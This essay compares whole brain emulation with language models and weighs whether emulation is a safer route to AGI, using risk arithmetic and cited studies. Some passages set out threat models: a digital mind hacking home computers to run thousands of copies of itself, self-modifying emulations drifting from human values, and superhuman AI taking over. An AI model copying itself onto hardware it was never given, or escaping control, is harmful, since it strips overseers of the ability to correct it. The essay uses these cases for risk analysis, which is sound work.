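The most useful comparison is with language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a huge collection of writing, and then train it further to follow instructions and behave in certain ways, a stage called post-training. The model stores the results in its weights, billions of adjustable numbers that work loosely like synaptic strengths in a brain.

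| | Emulated mind | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Where goals come from | The donor's genes and life | Training, which developers design but only partly control |
| Where knowledge comes from | One person's experience | Writing by millions of people |
| Choosing the knowledge beforehand | Only by choosing the donor | By choosing the training data |
| Inspecting the inner workings | Every value is readable, but few make sense | The same problem in a smaller system, with better tools |
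| Altering the system | Probably crude at first | Routine |
| Copying | Exact copies that then develop separately | Exact copies that stay the same until someone retrains them |

### Goals and knowledge

An emulation starts with its donor's motives, so the team's main decision is whom to scan. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, warn that a direct copy of a human brain would reproduce human failings, such as favouritism towards one's own group and mental shortcuts that make people easy to manipulate. They add that even a donor as admired as Gandhi would raise hard questions about identity and values. Developers of a language model can instead describe the character they want and train the model towards it, although training can fail to produce that character. This difference does not establish whether a donor's motives would be safer than trained ones.

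A language model draws on far more writing than any donor could read in a lifetime. According to *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), the weights of every current language model encode a "facsimile" of the world's philosophical literature. But donors know things that were never written down, such as what a colleague told them in private. Some of this knowledge is tacit. An experienced microscopist may recognise a spoiled sample at a glance but be unable to list the signs.

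Developers can also roughly choose what a language model learns by leaving material out of its training data. If they keep good records, they can sometimes work out where a habit came from. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) traces language models' stock denials about themselves to 650 million tokens (word fragments) of specially selected training text.

A brain comes with no record of what it has learned. A team could pick a donor who never studied a certain subject, but neither the team nor the donor could list everything the donor knows. The scan would capture all of that knowledge, because the brain does not store each subject in a separate place that a microscope could skip.

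### Inspecting and altering the system

A running emulation would give neuroscientists the state of every modelled neuron at every moment, which they have never had. But a team that copies a brain "without necessarily understanding it", as Sandberg (2013) puts it in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, would have a working mind whose neural data it could not interpret.

Language models are also hard to interpret, but they are smaller and more stable than an emulation would be. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion weights. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, roughly a thousand for each of those weights, and each synapse takes several numbers to describe. A language model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so what researchers learn about it remains true, whereas an emulation with full plasticity would change with every conversation.

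People could get to know an emulation by talking to it, as they do with each other. Mineault and colleagues cite Bostrom's argument that our long experience with humans would help us predict emulations, but they doubt it would help much with one running far faster than a person. Such experience would also tell us only how an emulation behaves, not what is going on inside it.

Altering an emulation would probably be harder than altering a language model. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, points out that engineers can design an AI to be easy to understand and modify, while an emulation has the brain's design, which people may not yet understand. The first edits might imitate drugs or brain surgery. Sotala also describes large-scale trial and error, in which researchers would make thousands of copies of an emulated person, change each one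 differently, test them for a long time and delete the failures.

Retraining a language model is cheap by comparison. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) retrained versions of ChatGPT on the complete works of individual authors. They put the median cost of retraining the model and generating enough text to fill a novel at $81 per author.

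The gap might narrow. Zanichelli and colleagues note that newer brain-simulation software supports automatic differentiation, which developers use to calculate how to adjust each weight when they train a neural network. In principle, engineers could use it to train an emulation towards some desired behaviour without understanding the brain any better. This is an inference from what the software can do, and nobody has tried it on anything close to a person. Such training might also damage memories that rely on the same synapses.

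### Copying

Raising and training a skilled worker takes two or three decades. Sotala observes that copying an existing digital mind costs no more than the hardware to run it. That applies to both emulations and language models, but copies of an emulation would behave differently afterwards from copies of a language model.

Copies of a language model remain identical because conversations do not change the weights. Developers can collect the work of many copies, train one new model on it, and distribute the result to everyone. Copies of an emulated mind would start with the same memories and then diverge. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) assumes, as most writers do, that an emulation inherits its donor's traits and is then shaped by its own experiences. Sotala mentions work on merging separate minds, but different synapses would have changed in two copies that had lived apart, and nobody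 knows how to combine those changes.

The number of copies depends on the computers available. Sotala once estimated that a single digital mind could hack enough home computers to run 12,000 copies of itself, assuming that each copy needed $10^{13}$ calculations a second. A detailed emulation needs more like $10^{18}$, and at that rate the same hacked computers would supply only about an eighth of what one emulation requires:

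$$\frac{12{,}000 \times 10^{13}}{10^{18}} = 0.12$$

### What an emulation inherits, and what it gains from being software

An emulation would inherit its donor's memories, character and loyalties, and would probably still love the donor's children. It would also inherit the donor's weaknesses, including boredom, fatigue and any fears or feelings of gratitude that another person could exploit.

Unlike its donor, an emulation would be software, so operators could copy it, back it up, pause it, change its speed and edit it. All of this is already possible with language models. Developers save a model's weights at intervals during training and can return to any saved version. A model does nothing between requests, so a user can resume a stored conversation a year later as if no time had passed. Faster hardware produces faster answers, up to a limit, and developers can edit a model by retraining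 it.

So none of the software properties is special to emulations, but applying them to a person would be new. Sotala, drawing on earlier work by Carl Shulman, describes an emulated worker whose employer saves a snapshot while the worker is rested and keen. When the worker tires, the employer deletes that copy and starts again from the snapshot. The emulation can still get tired, but the employer never has to deal with it. Similarly, if the donor was anxious or grieving on the day of the scan, every copy started from that scan would begin in the same mood.

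Sotala calculates that a mind running 10% faster than a person would gain more than an extra month of thinking each year. For a language model this means more output, but an emulated person would also live through that month, and their experience would slowly diverge from that of friends and family.

### A language model trained on one person

Some systems fall between an emulation and ordinary AI, and the easiest to build is a language model trained on one person's words. In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) retrained GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They put ten questions to Dennett and to the model, and kept four of the model's answers to each question without selecting for quality. Experts on Dennett's work then tried to pick his answer out of the five. They succeeded about half the time,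 compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

The model had clearly learned Dennett's style, but it was less reliable about his views. Some answers sounded like him but contained claims he would never have endorsed. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also expected that experts would easily have exposed the model in a longer conversation.

Style seems to be the easiest part of a writer to copy. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked readers with training in creative writing to compare short passages by their retrained models with passages by skilled human imitators. The researchers estimate that these readers would choose the model's passage as more faithful to the author's style about 74% of the time. Authors who had written more were no easier to imitate, which suggests that a model can learn a style from a modest amount of text. However, the models' passages were compared only with other imitations,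 and a good imitation of a novelist's prose reveals little about the novelist's private life.

Predicting what a person will do is harder, and the results so far seem to conflict. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Park and colleagues built "digital twins" of people from interviews and surveys. The twins matched people's answers to a large social survey 86% as well as the people matched their own answers when asked again. But Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got much worse results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They gave a language model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between person and twin was only 0.20.

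The explanation is that a high accuracy score requires little knowledge of the individual. People agree on many questions, so a model can do well by giving the usual answer. The twins that Peng and colleagues tested had scored 88% on an earlier test like Park's. In the new studies, Peng and colleagues compared them with simpler methods:

| What the model received about each person | Accuracy (1 is perfect) | Correlation with the person |
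|---|---|---|
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers barely improved accuracy over a short list of facts such as age, income and political party. The correlations show that the answers helped the model tell people apart, but only slightly.

Social media posts may be even less informative. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four models people's Facebook posts and asked the models to complete a 60-question personality test as each person would. The posts did not consistently improve the answers, and the models often did badly with people whose scores were unusually high or low. More text did not reliably reduce the errors.

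These were older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and newer ones may extract more from the same posts. But they would still have the same gaps as the model trained on a diary, which is why *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every digital twin "lossy". Such a model preserves the person's style and many of their stated opinions, and gives a rough idea of how similar people behave, but it lacks the person's unrecorded memories and tacit skills.

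### Embodied digital twins

An embodied digital twin learns from brain recordings as well as behaviour. In Mineault and colleagues' proposed version, engineers train a neural network to predict the next moment of brain activity from the moments before, much as a language model predicts the next word. They then connect the network to a virtual body with simulated senses and train it further in a virtual world. This top-down approach reproduces overall activity and behaviour without copying each circuit, whereas conventional emulation builds up from neurons and synapses.

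In the best-known example, researchers trained a neural network to move a simulated rat's body the way real rats move. The network's activity came to resemble activity in the brain circuits that control movement in real rats, though nobody had copied those circuits.

This approach might not need a recording of every neuron, because neurons tend to act in coordinated patterns. Mineault and colleagues estimate that about 30 independent patterns describe the recorded activity of a worm with 300 neurons, and that a few hundred describe a zebrafish larva's. For the mouse, their estimates range from about 10,000 to a million. Even a million is far fewer than the mouse's 70 million neurons, but the range is too wide to be much help in planning a human twin. The largest collections of single-neuron recordings also come mostly from fish and mice.

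Even a working digital twin of a brain can't predict the brain's activity exactly for long, just as weather forecasts fail after a while. Mineault and colleagues therefore suggest also testing whether the twin has the right "neural climate", the overall pattern of activity over long periods. Another option is an embodied Turing test, in which a judge watches a virtual beaver and decides whether it behaves as real beavers do.

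A twin could pass both tests and still contain very little that is specific to any individual. To pass the beaver test, it only has to behave normally for its species. Recordings also capture only what a brain does while the equipment is running. If a donor does not think about a childhood holiday during those hours, the memory may have almost no effect on the data, even though it remains in the donor's synapses. A human twin might therefore walk, react and perhaps talk like the donor but lack most of the donor's memories.

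Later work has not yet produced a human twin. *Mus siliconus* (2026) proposes a mouse twin that would combine neural activity, body mechanics and touch, and *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026) is also about rodents.

### Distilled emulations

If a distilled emulation learns to imitate the full one only from its conversations, it resembles the Dennett model, except that engineers could keep asking the full emulation new questions, which they couldn't do with Dennett's finished books. The distilled version could contain memories the donor had never told anyone, as long as somebody asked about them during training. It would probably invent answers about memories nobody had asked about.

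Engineers could also train the copy on the emulation's internal activity, one brain region at a time. This would supply far more information than conversation and might preserve habits of thought that are hard to put into words. With either method, engineers would have some choice over what to pass on. For example, they might train the copy only on an emulated accountant's professional work and leave out the family memories. Nobody has tested how cleanly the two can be separated, and an accountant's judgement may depend on experiences that seem unrelated to accounting.

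### An emulation with its gaps filled in

Since nobody can record every neuron in a human brain, Mineault and colleagues expect machine learning to fill in some of the properties of its cells and synapses. The effect on the donor's memories depends on what is missing. If the scan records every synapse accurately and software fills in the electrical properties typical of each type of neuron, most of the memories might survive, though the emulation's temperament might differ slightly from the donor's. But if the scan misses the strengths of many synapses and software fills in typical values, any memories stored in those strengths are lost.

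Machine learning can find faint evidence in a scan that a human would overlook, but it cannot restore information the scan never captured. It can easily hide the loss, however, because the more realistic the values it produces, the more natural the emulation will seem, even where it no longer resembles the donor.

A team might also be tempted to fix a faulty emulation by adjusting it until its answers match the donor's diaries and videos. That would make it more like a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense. A fair test would use facts about the donor that the engineers never had, such as a memory only an old friend could confirm.

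### Neuromorphic AI

Neuromorphic AI uses the brain's methods without copying any particular person's brain. For example, its designers might use a learning rule found in the cortex and train the system on ordinary data. Its goals and knowledge therefore come from training, as a language model's do.

The boundary between an emulated mind and AI built from scratch is less clear when engineers copy a real wiring diagram. Mineault and colleagues describe a project in which researchers built an artificial neural network with the wiring of the fly's visual system, then trained its other settings on visual tasks. The network reproduced how individual cells respond. A human version would keep a person's wiring, but training would overwrite the strengths of the connections. How much of that person remained would depend on how much of memory lies in the pattern of connections rather than in their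 strengths.

### Have language models made emulations less distinctive?

Language models have already delivered much of what once made emulation seem special, the promise of human-like intelligence without a theory of intelligence. Their developers did not need to explain how people reason to build models that can discuss human values and solve problems in ordinary language. Some models can also predict human behaviour. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* cites Centaur, a model specialised for this purpose, which improved predictions for people and experiments not in its training data.

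AI models resemble humans only to a degree. *Synthetic Personalities* reports evidence, from a large set of behavioural tests on several model families, that post-training makes models behave less like people. Peng and colleagues found that their digital twins were too rational and leaned on stereotypes. A model can also describe kindness accurately without kindness influencing what it does. In a successful emulation, the donor's kindness would affect decisions through the same mechanisms as it did in the donor's brain.

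Even so, the view is largely right about general abilities, since someone who wants broad knowledge or competent reasoning has little reason to wait for an emulation. But the view is wrong about individuals, because language models learn mainly from what people have written down or recorded.

Consciousness may be another difference. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people with expertise in AI, philosophy and related fields. The respondents thought brain simulations were the kind of software most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected the first conscious software to be a machine-learning system. The sample probably overrepresented people who already took digital minds seriously.

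## Whether emulation is a safer route than AI built from scratch

The main safety argument for emulation is that an emulated mind would start with a person's motives, whereas training can give an AI built from scratch motives that nobody intended. This argument was once popular among people who thought about advanced AI. Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* describes an informal poll at a 2009 workshop where the vast majority of participants thought emulation would allow a safer path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

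For the argument to succeed, five claims have to be true:

- A faithful emulation has human motives.
- Builders can reach the necessary fidelity and check that they have reached it.
- The motives survive high speed, copying, isolation and self-modification.
- Emulations arrive early enough to matter.
- AI built from scratch does not then overtake them.

The claim about motives holds up fairly well, but the claims about timing do not, mostly because of what AI built from scratch can already do.

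### Human motives

If the copy is faithful, it has the donor's motives more or less by definition. According to *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017), developers of an AI built from scratch need a way to give a machine any chosen goal and a way to specify values like fairness and happiness in a form the machine can use. Builders of an emulation could skip both tasks, because whatever makes the donor care about fairness is copied with the rest of the brain.

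Language models have since made the second task much easier. But a model that can describe fairness may still not act fairly, so emulation keeps some of the advantage Eth described.

Human motives are often bad. In the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon illustrated the downside of human values with a picture of marching soldiers. Eth replies that the world already contains billions of minds with human-level intelligence and none has managed to take it over, so one more would probably fail too, and people would have time to stop an emulation that turned out to be dangerous.

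This is a good reply for a single emulation running at human speed. But ambitious people fail partly because they need others' help, get tired and eventually die. An emulation that could copy itself would escape some of these limits. The human safety record comes from people in human circumstances, so we may not learn much from it about how the same motives would play out in software.

### Fidelity

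Eth gives two reasons to expect builders could make an emulation safe enough. The brain tolerates small disturbances, so minor mistakes might do no harm, and psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies. Operators could also run tests on an emulation that are impossible with a person. Salamon suggests starting it repeatedly from the same point and observing it each time. The emulation would not remember the earlier tests, though it might guess that it was being tested.

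A sceptical memo from 2026, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, argues that an emulation with slightly wrong plasticity rules could keep the donor's abilities but lose the donor's personality. Patients who lose a lot of brain tissue to injury or surgery can still think and speak, yet a one-amino-acid difference in the enzyme COMT measurably affects cognitive style. The memo warns that uploading could produce someone who is "effectively drunk or insane".

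If that is right, ability survives copying errors better than character does, which is bad for safety because the typical faulty emulation would be competent but have altered motives. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), includes a related worry that copying human values might require higher fidelity than making an emulation that can do useful work. A company could then have an emulation it could sell before it had one it could trust. Psychiatric tests would catch some of these cases, but nobody knows how well they would work on a mind with faults that no living brain has.

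Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, takes seriously the possibility that the first widely used emulations would not be stable, loyal or humane. The title suggests using such emulations to make trustworthy ones, but people would then have to supervise capable minds with doubtful motives, which is the same problem that makes AI built from scratch dangerous.

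### Whether the motives would last

An emulation that starts out perfect could still change. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in its profile of whole brain emulation, doubts that human motives would necessarily persist in such an alien environment. Mineault and colleagues make a similar point using identical twins, who share their genes but can lead very different lives.

Copying would subject emulations to a kind of evolution. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that this would favour groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. For example, an employer would presumably find it easier to use copies that don't mind being deleted at the end of a task. Shulman thinks such groups could increase the risk that human values lose out, but could also make global coordination problems easier to solve.

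Self-modification is riskier still. Salamon compares the brain to "spaghetti code", which is hard to improve on purpose, but points out that people could still try variations and copy whichever worked. Edited emulations could quickly become inhuman. Eth replies that emulations would not want to turn themselves into agents they would dislike. That is probably true, but it only helps if an emulation can predict what an edit will do and controls its own edits, and an emulated worker might be able to do neither.

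Operators could limit the drift by restarting emulations often from a saved state. A copy that runs for one day has little time to change, but it can pass on to the next copy only what it can write down. Serious research takes months, so operators would have to choose between keeping emulations close to the donor and letting them learn from their work.

### Timing, and how far AI has come

Emulation has one advantage in timing, because society would probably have some warning before it arrived. As 80,000 Hours notes, researchers will very likely emulate simple animals such as worms before they emulate people.

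Emulation is unlikely to arrive before AI built from scratch. The memo quotes Schons's optimistic estimate of the late 2040s for the first human emulation, with a possible delay of another 20 to 50 years. The memo's own forecast is that AGI will arrive within 20 years, and probably within five to ten.

AI built from scratch is already very capable, while nobody has yet emulated a worm's brain. As of late 2026, the leading models write much of the software at the companies that build them, prove new results in mathematics, and work through long tasks with little supervision.

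Emulations that arrived late would also struggle to catch up with AI. According to the memo, the 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. The memo argues that this gap will persist because evolution did not design the brain for efficient computing, and much of what the brain does has nothing to do with abstract thought. A faithful emulation would reproduce these inefficiencies, which AI developers can remove from their own systems.

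Even if emulations arrived first, they might not stay ahead of AI built from scratch. Salamon points out that if human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it faster. Emulation would therefore be a stage on the way to AGI, unless someone permanently stopped AGI research.

### Two dangerous transitions

Bostrom's best-known objection in *Superintelligence* to building emulations first is that people would have to survive two dangerous transitions, one to a world with emulations and another to a world with more powerful AI built from scratch. If AI comes first, they face only the second. Someone might still build emulations afterwards, but a superintelligence with good values could presumably keep that step safe.

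A little arithmetic shows what emulation would have to achieve. Let $r$ be the risk of disaster if AI comes first. Let $a$ be the risk from the arrival of emulations, and $b$ the risk from AI that arrives after them. Emulation is the safer order only if

$$1 - (1-a)(1-b) < r$$

If, for illustration, $r$ is 20% and $a$ is 5%, then $b$ has to be below 15.8%, so emulations would need to make the later AI transition about a fifth less dangerous to break even. If $a$ is 15%, $b$ has to be below 5.9%, and emulations would need to make that transition about 70% less dangerous.

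#### How the first transition could make the second safer

Salamon mainly argues that fast emulations would give a country with a lead over its rivals more time to work on safety. If the country were four years ahead, as the United States was with the atomic bomb, and its emulations thought a thousand times faster than people, they would have four thousand subjective years to design careful safety measures. Computers would also seem to them to improve more slowly. Salamon mentions a joke by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months, a period that fast emulations would experience as much longer.

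These arguments look weaker at realistic speeds. An emulation that runs five times faster than a person would get twenty years of thinking time in four calendar years, and seven and a half years in 18 months. The extra time would still be useful, but the emulations would have to spend it on safety. If they also worked on making AI more powerful, the danger would arrive sooner too.

*Superintelligence 27* lists other benefits. The arrival of AI should be less explosive if the world already has many fast emulations, because the AI would be less of a leap beyond them. Minds should also find it easier to control an AI that is only slightly more capable than they are. But the memo projects that all the world's AI chips at the end of 2027 could run only about 5,000 emulations, and that 1% of the chips could run 50. A few dozen emulated people would hardly narrow the gap between humanity and a superintelligence.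 The argument therefore works only if emulations first become far cheaper to run and AI is delayed until they do.

Eth also suggests that early emulations might be unusually ethical, since the public would probably argue about whom to scan. For the longer run, Eth relies on Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which predicts an economy of emulated workers who are smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people today. The evidence that they would also coordinate better is weaker. Such workers should be good at building AI safely. Eth admits that Hanson's economy is also fiercely competitive, and firms might treat safeguards as optional. Hanson also assumes that emulations arrive long before AGI would have, which now looks unlikely.

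#### How dangerous the first transition would be

The case for emulation first also depends on the first transition being fairly safe. Eth expects it to be slow, because the brain is messy and hard to improve. *Superintelligence 27* notes that it could be abrupt, because a half-finished emulation may be of little use, whereas operators can copy a finished one at once. A slow transition makes it more likely that several competing powers will end up with the technology, which Bostrom also considers a danger.

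According to the reading-group summary, Bostrom concludes that emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but that its overall effect is unclear once the second transition is included. Emulation looks better to someone who doubts that humans can learn to control AI by themselves and expects the two technologies to arrive close together. Eth is more confident that developing emulation first would be safer, provided that the research does not also speed up neuromorphic AI.

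### Three proposed uses

People who favor emulation for safety propose three uses for it: copying trusted people as workers, improving one emulation step by step into a superintelligence, and studying an emulation to learn about human values. Each use needs different things to go right.

#### Trusted people as workers

This is the most common proposal. In the 2009 poll abstract, Salamon argues that people could prepare for emulated workers in advance, using what psychologists already know to choose candidates and design institutions with the right incentives. Many fast copies could then monitor later, less humanlike AI. In the talk, Salamon also imagines placing thoroughly tested copies in fixed roles, so that the whole system behaves more predictably than any individual in it. Salamon compares this to the Panopticon, a design for a prison under constant surveillance, and accepts that moral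 objections might rule it out.

The memo objects that an hour of an emulation's work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The scan would also kill the donor. Since the living donor can do the same job, a copy is worth having only when one trusted person isn't enough or isn't fast enough. Some people might trust emulations for political reasons, but the memo predicts that ordinary humans with AI tools would serve just as well.

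The memo also questions whether an emulation would be more trustworthy than an AI, because developers can see more of what happens inside a language model and will have put far more effort into testing it. This part of the case is less convincing, because developers still cannot reliably read a model's motives, and people have a lot of practice judging one another. But their judgments would be less reliable with someone who had just woken up as software, perhaps with subtle brain damage.

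#### An emulation improved into a superintelligence

The most ambitious plan is to start with a good person and make them smarter. *Biological superintelligence* suggests, for example, adding neurons to an emulation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* opposes the research because of what partial progress would reveal, but still expects a true human emulation to be very helpful, since it could raise its own intelligence and then somehow stop AI from killing everyone.

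In the best version of this plan, every change is small, and the person tests each new version before going further. The trouble is that errors add up. If each of 100 upgrades had an independent 1% chance of damaging the person's values without anyone noticing, the chance of getting through all of them unharmed would be

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

A damaged version would also judge the next upgrade. Real upgrades might be safer or riskier than this, but the memo gives a reason to expect trouble. Small chemical changes already alter personality, and making someone much more intelligent is a far larger change. According to the memo, the effects would probably be harder to interpret than those of changes to an artificial system whose design people control.

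This plan also depends the most on restraint from AI developers, who would all have to stop improving systems that were already better than the emulation and easier to upgrade.

#### A specimen of human values

The third use requires the least of an emulation. Researchers would study it to learn what people value and how the brain produces those values, then apply the results to AI. Foresight Institute's *Advancing safe AI* describes the hope that emulation could improve our understanding of human nature in a way that makes alignment possible. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* notes that a civilisation could preserve entire minds and ask them what they think about future choices. Eth suggests that emulations could also provide the feedback that AI learns values from, much faster than people could.

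Speed is the weakest of these benefits. Eth cites Hanson's estimate that emulations might think 1,000 times faster than people, but if they were only five times faster, it would be cheaper to hire more people. According to the memo, researchers can interview, survey and experiment on living humans without killing them, and language models have already learned from much of what humans have written about morality. A single donor would not represent everybody, so researchers might have to scan many.

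Unlike interviews, an emulation would still offer a working example of a mind that acts on its values. But to build the same trait into an AI, researchers would have to understand how it works, and emulation is attractive because it does not require that understanding. The memo adds that emulation research would probably produce any useful discoveries about the brain's reward circuits long before anyone finished an emulation.

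An emulation may be more valuable in the long run, since people might want to consult it about what humanity would choose after centuries of careful thought. The memo deliberately sets aside most such long-term uses, but it warns that this kind of extended reflection would be the hardest thing to emulate, speed up and check.

### Emulation during a halt to AI development

According to the memo, there is no apparent way for emulations to matter if companies keep developing AI freely. In the most hopeful case, governments recognise the danger and agree to halt AI development worldwide, leaving time to build and use emulations. The memo then discusses how much it would help to fund emulation research now.

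Its model assumes that the halt has the same chance $h$ of collapsing each month, and that emulations take $T$ months to build. Funding makes them arrive $\Delta$ months sooner. That matters only if the halt lasts almost exactly long enough, and collapses in the gap between the earlier arrival date and the later one. The chance of this is approximately

$$V = h\,\Delta\,e^{-hT}$$

The factor $e^{-hT}$ is the chance that the halt survives for $T$ months, and $h\Delta$ is the chance that it collapses during the short gap. If the halt is very stable, emulations arrive in time anyway. If it is very fragile, it collapses long before they are ready. The gain is greatest in between, when $h = 1/T$ and the halt lasts $T$ months on average. With $T = 12$ and $\Delta = 0.3$, that maximum is

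$$V^* = \frac{\Delta}{eT} = \frac{0.3}{2.718 \times 12} \approx 0.9\%$$

The next table applies the same formula to other values, changing one input at a time.

| Change from the memo's best case | Gain from earlier arrival |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9% |
| The halt lasts 3 months on average, not 12 | 0.2% |
| The halt lasts 5 years on average | 0.4% |
| Emulations take 6 months to build | 1.5% |
| Emulations take 24 months to build | 0.3% |
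| Emulations arrive 3 months sooner, not 0.3 | About 9% |

The gain is directly proportional to $\Delta$, so it depends heavily on the figure of 0.3 months, which is the memo's guess at how much time $100 million of research funding before AGI would save. For example, if AGI is ten years away, the memo assumes that all the field's work before then will save two months in total and that the $100 million is 15% of the field's spending, which gives 0.3 months. The two-month total is so small because the memo assumes that advanced AI will quickly redo most of the earlier work. If ten years of neuroscience would save six months instead, the gain would triple.

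In the same best case, the chance that emulations arrive before the halt ends is $e^{-1}$, or about 37%, which is a separate figure from the 0.9%. The chance would rise to 61% if the halt lasted two years on average instead of one. Making the halt last longer would therefore help emulation far more than starting the research slightly earlier.

The 12-month figure also depends on advanced AI doing the intellectual work. A halt could ban better AI but allow the use of existing systems, while a stricter one might ban those too. If emulations took ten years to build without that help, a halt with an expected length of one year would have less than a 0.01% chance of lasting that long.

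To estimate the total benefit of the funding, the memo lowers the gain to 0.3%, since the halt is unlikely to have the ideal length. It then multiplies this by a 10% chance that emulations are useful in principle, a 10% chance that world politics permits a halt, and a reduction in existential risk of 10 percentage points if emulations arrive in time:

$$0.003 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 3 \times 10^{-6}$$

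A $100 million grant would therefore have about a one in 330,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. The memo calls this poor value but says a $10 million grant might be worthwhile.

The result depends much more on the two 10% guesses than on how long the halt lasts. Choosing the ideal length would only triple the benefit, while raising both guesses to 50% would multiply it by 25. Supporters and sceptics of emulation disagree mainly about whether a copied person would be useful and whether governments would agree to a halt, and the formula cannot settle either question.

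## What emulation research gives away before it succeeds

Research on whole brain emulation could speed up other kinds of AI long before anyone emulates a person. Scientists who want to copy a brain have to learn a lot about how brains produce intelligence, and AI developers could use that knowledge. The knowledge therefore poses an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information. Some people who would welcome an emulated person oppose the research for this reason.

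Even if the builders of an emulation did not set out to understand the brain, their data would probably teach neuroscientists how parts of it work. Engineers could then use those lessons to make neuromorphic AI, which borrows the brain's methods. Bostrom raised an early version of this worry in *Superintelligence*, and 80,000 Hours repeats it in its profile of the field. Bostrom thinks neuromorphic AI is less safe than other kinds, probably because it could have the brain's messy, poorly understood mechanisms without any person's motives.

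### Why the research might be harmful by default

A 2026 post, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, extends the worry to nearly everything on the way to emulation. The argument has four premises:

1. Researchers will make partial brain emulations, which are working models of some part or function of a brain, before they can emulate a whole one.
2. Partial emulations can have some of the brain's abilities without its decency.
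3. AI developers will use them.
4. Faster progress in AI makes a catastrophe more likely.

The author concludes that a project would do great good if it solved every problem of emulation, but would do harm if it solved only 5% or even 95% of them. Since emulation is hard, most projects that make progress will stop before solving them all.

A simple inequality shows what a project would need to overcome this. Suppose its partial results add $H$ to the risk of catastrophe whether or not it finishes, and a finished emulation would reduce the risk by $B$. If the project has a chance $p$ of finishing in time, it is worthwhile only if

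$$pB > H$$

For example, if $B$ is 10 percentage points and $H$ is 1 point, the project needs more than a 10% chance of finishing before AI built from scratch makes emulation irrelevant. Few people who study the question would give it odds that good unless AI development halts.

The claim that partial emulations come first is the easiest to accept. Some parts of the brain are much harder to study than others, because they lie deep, contain rare cell types or change slowly, so for years researchers will be able to model some parts but not the rest. The author also defines partial emulation broadly enough to include an accurate long-term model of a single neuron, which could not speak or think, and the methods for making one.

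A brain model that lacks a few parts might be capable but cruel, because a person's kindness depends on many parts of the brain working together. Machine learning makes this more likely. Builders who cannot measure how neurons change over several hours might train a substitute rule until the model performs well. But many rules might perform well, and only one of them is the rule that human neurons follow. An emulation might therefore behave like a person for 30 seconds and then slowly become something else as its artificial learning rules alter it.

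The claim about AI developers is harder to judge, since the author accepts that AI has taken little from neuroscience so far. The author thinks this is because neuroscientists have not yet learned enough that is worth taking. In the comments, a supporter of emulation objected that a careful project would start with flies and mice, and that an emulated mouse would never become a superintelligence however long it ran. The author replied that somebody else could take the mouse's cortex, enlarge it greatly and train it like any other AI. Nobody knows whether that would work, but the argument requires only that the mouse cortex be a useful ingredient.

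The author expects superhuman AI to wipe out humanity unless people first learn how to make it safe, and faster progress would leave less time for that. Someone who thinks the risk is lower can still accept the argument, but would use a smaller $H$.

### Attempts to keep the knowledge contained

The author thinks secrecy would not solve this problem, because one large project that released nothing until it had a whole emulation would leak, or would fail because it was cut off from other scientists. The size of the task makes a leak more likely. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, scanning one human brain in a year would take 1,500 to 4,000 people at the busiest point, including those who build the microscopes. Some would later change jobs and take what they knew with them. Rivals might also learn a lot just from hearing that a method had worked.

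Another idea is to copy the brain without understanding it. A team with a perfect scanner and an unlimited computer could record every atom and run the result without learning anything about intelligence. The author accepts that this makes sense in principle, but real teams need shortcuts. They would have to test draft models on small pieces of brain and find out which details they could omit. A team that can copy a whole brain can also copy a small piece of cortex, so its tools would be useful to AI developers even if it never studied the results.

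Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who disagrees with much of the post, is even more doubtful about copying a brain without understanding it. In the same discussion, he pointed out that the fastest modern computers cannot run the 1972 video game *Pong* in real time if they have to simulate every transistor in the machine. Engineers can easily get the game running at that speed once they know what the circuits are for. If brains are similar, builders will have to understand the brain's algorithm before they can run it, which contradicts the central assumption of Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap.

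A project could also leave out plasticity and copy only the fast electrical signals, on the theory that the dangerous knowledge is how neurons learn. The author replies that the resulting emulation might match its donor for a second or perhaps 30 seconds, but could not form new concepts or lasting memories. It would be about as useful as existing language models.

This reply may be too quick, because operators could restart a short-lived emulation many times and have each copy pass notes to the next. One commenter proposed something like this. The author asked whether emulated people who each last 30 seconds could, in any workable arrangement, do enough good within five years, and what they could do that current AI could not. Nobody in the discussion had a convincing answer.

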